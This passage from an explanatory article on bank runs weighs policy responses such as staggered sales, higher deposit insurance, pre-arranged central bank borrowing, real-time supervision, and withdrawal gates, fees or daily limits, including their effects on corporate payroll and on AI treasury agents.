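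Staggered selling helps in fire sales because it gives buyers time to arrive. It also helped in Kohli's simulation, though less than different risk limits did. But a fund whose lender demands repayment today cannot spread its sales over five days. Staggering therefore works best alongside limits on borrowing, which reduce the number of funds that have to sell.

When depositors leave because they expect others to leave, insurance and central bank lending deal with the cause directly. In a 2023 review, the FDIC favoured much higher insurance limits for accounts that businesses use for payments such as payroll. A treasury agent would then have little reason to move payroll money, however many other agents left. Congress would have to change the law, and banks would pay higher premiums. Companies would also monitor their bank's safety less closely, which could let a badly run bank grow for longer.

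Central bank loans avoid most of these problems but need preparation. Michael Hsu, then the acting US Comptroller of the Currency, proposed in 2024 that banks be able to cover five days of severe withdrawals, partly by arranging in advance to borrow from the Federal Reserve. The Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and economists, suggested that banks pledge enough assets to the central bank to cover all the funding that could be withdrawn in a run.

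In the earlier example, the bank has $5 billion in cash and $16 billion of uninsured deposits, so it must be able to borrow the other $11 billion. If the central bank lends 80 cents for each dollar of assets, the bank has to pledge $13.75 billion of them in advance. It could then pay every uninsured depositor, even if they all left within minutes, as long as the loan arrived automatically. However, the bank cannot use the pledged assets to borrow elsewhere, and the central bank could lose money if they turned out to be worth less than it had lent.

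Supervisors would need to see the run while it was happening. One proposal, made in a Banking Dive interview, is to challenge the industry to develop a first version of a system that would let them do so within six months to a year, possibly with the help of AI coding agents. The same system could cover stablecoin issuers and insurers, which can also have runs.

Identity checks may slow bank runs less than they do today. Opening an account at another bank currently takes days, but the IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) suggests that an AI tool could open accounts for a customer who has uploaded the necessary documents. A regulator who wanted to keep this delay would have to impose it deliberately, and it would also hold up customers who only wanted a better interest rate.

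### Trapping the payroll

Gates have the most obvious drawback, because a company that can't reach its cash may be unable to pay its staff. Suppose a company with $12 million in a fund owes $4 million in wages on Friday, and the fund blocks withdrawals for ten business days. If the company can borrow the $4 million at 8% a year, two weeks' interest costs about $12,000, which is only a nuisance. But a small company may have no credit line, or have one only at the bank that is in trouble. Its staff would then go unpaid even though the company had three times the money it needed in the fund.

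Unlike a gate, a fee keeps cash available to companies that need it urgently, while giving agents with no urgent need a reason to wait. At 1%, the company would pay $40,000 to withdraw the money for its wages, but it would probably prefer that to missing payroll.

A daily withdrawal limit is another compromise. If the example bank let each company withdraw 5% of its uninsured balance a day, it would pay out at most $800 million a day, and its $5 billion in cash would last about six days instead of three minutes. A company with $10 million there could withdraw $500,000 a day, which would cover some payrolls but not others. US law would also have to change, because banks must repay ordinary checking deposits on demand. And if the limit applied only in a crisis, treasury agents would have a reason to withdraw money just before one began.
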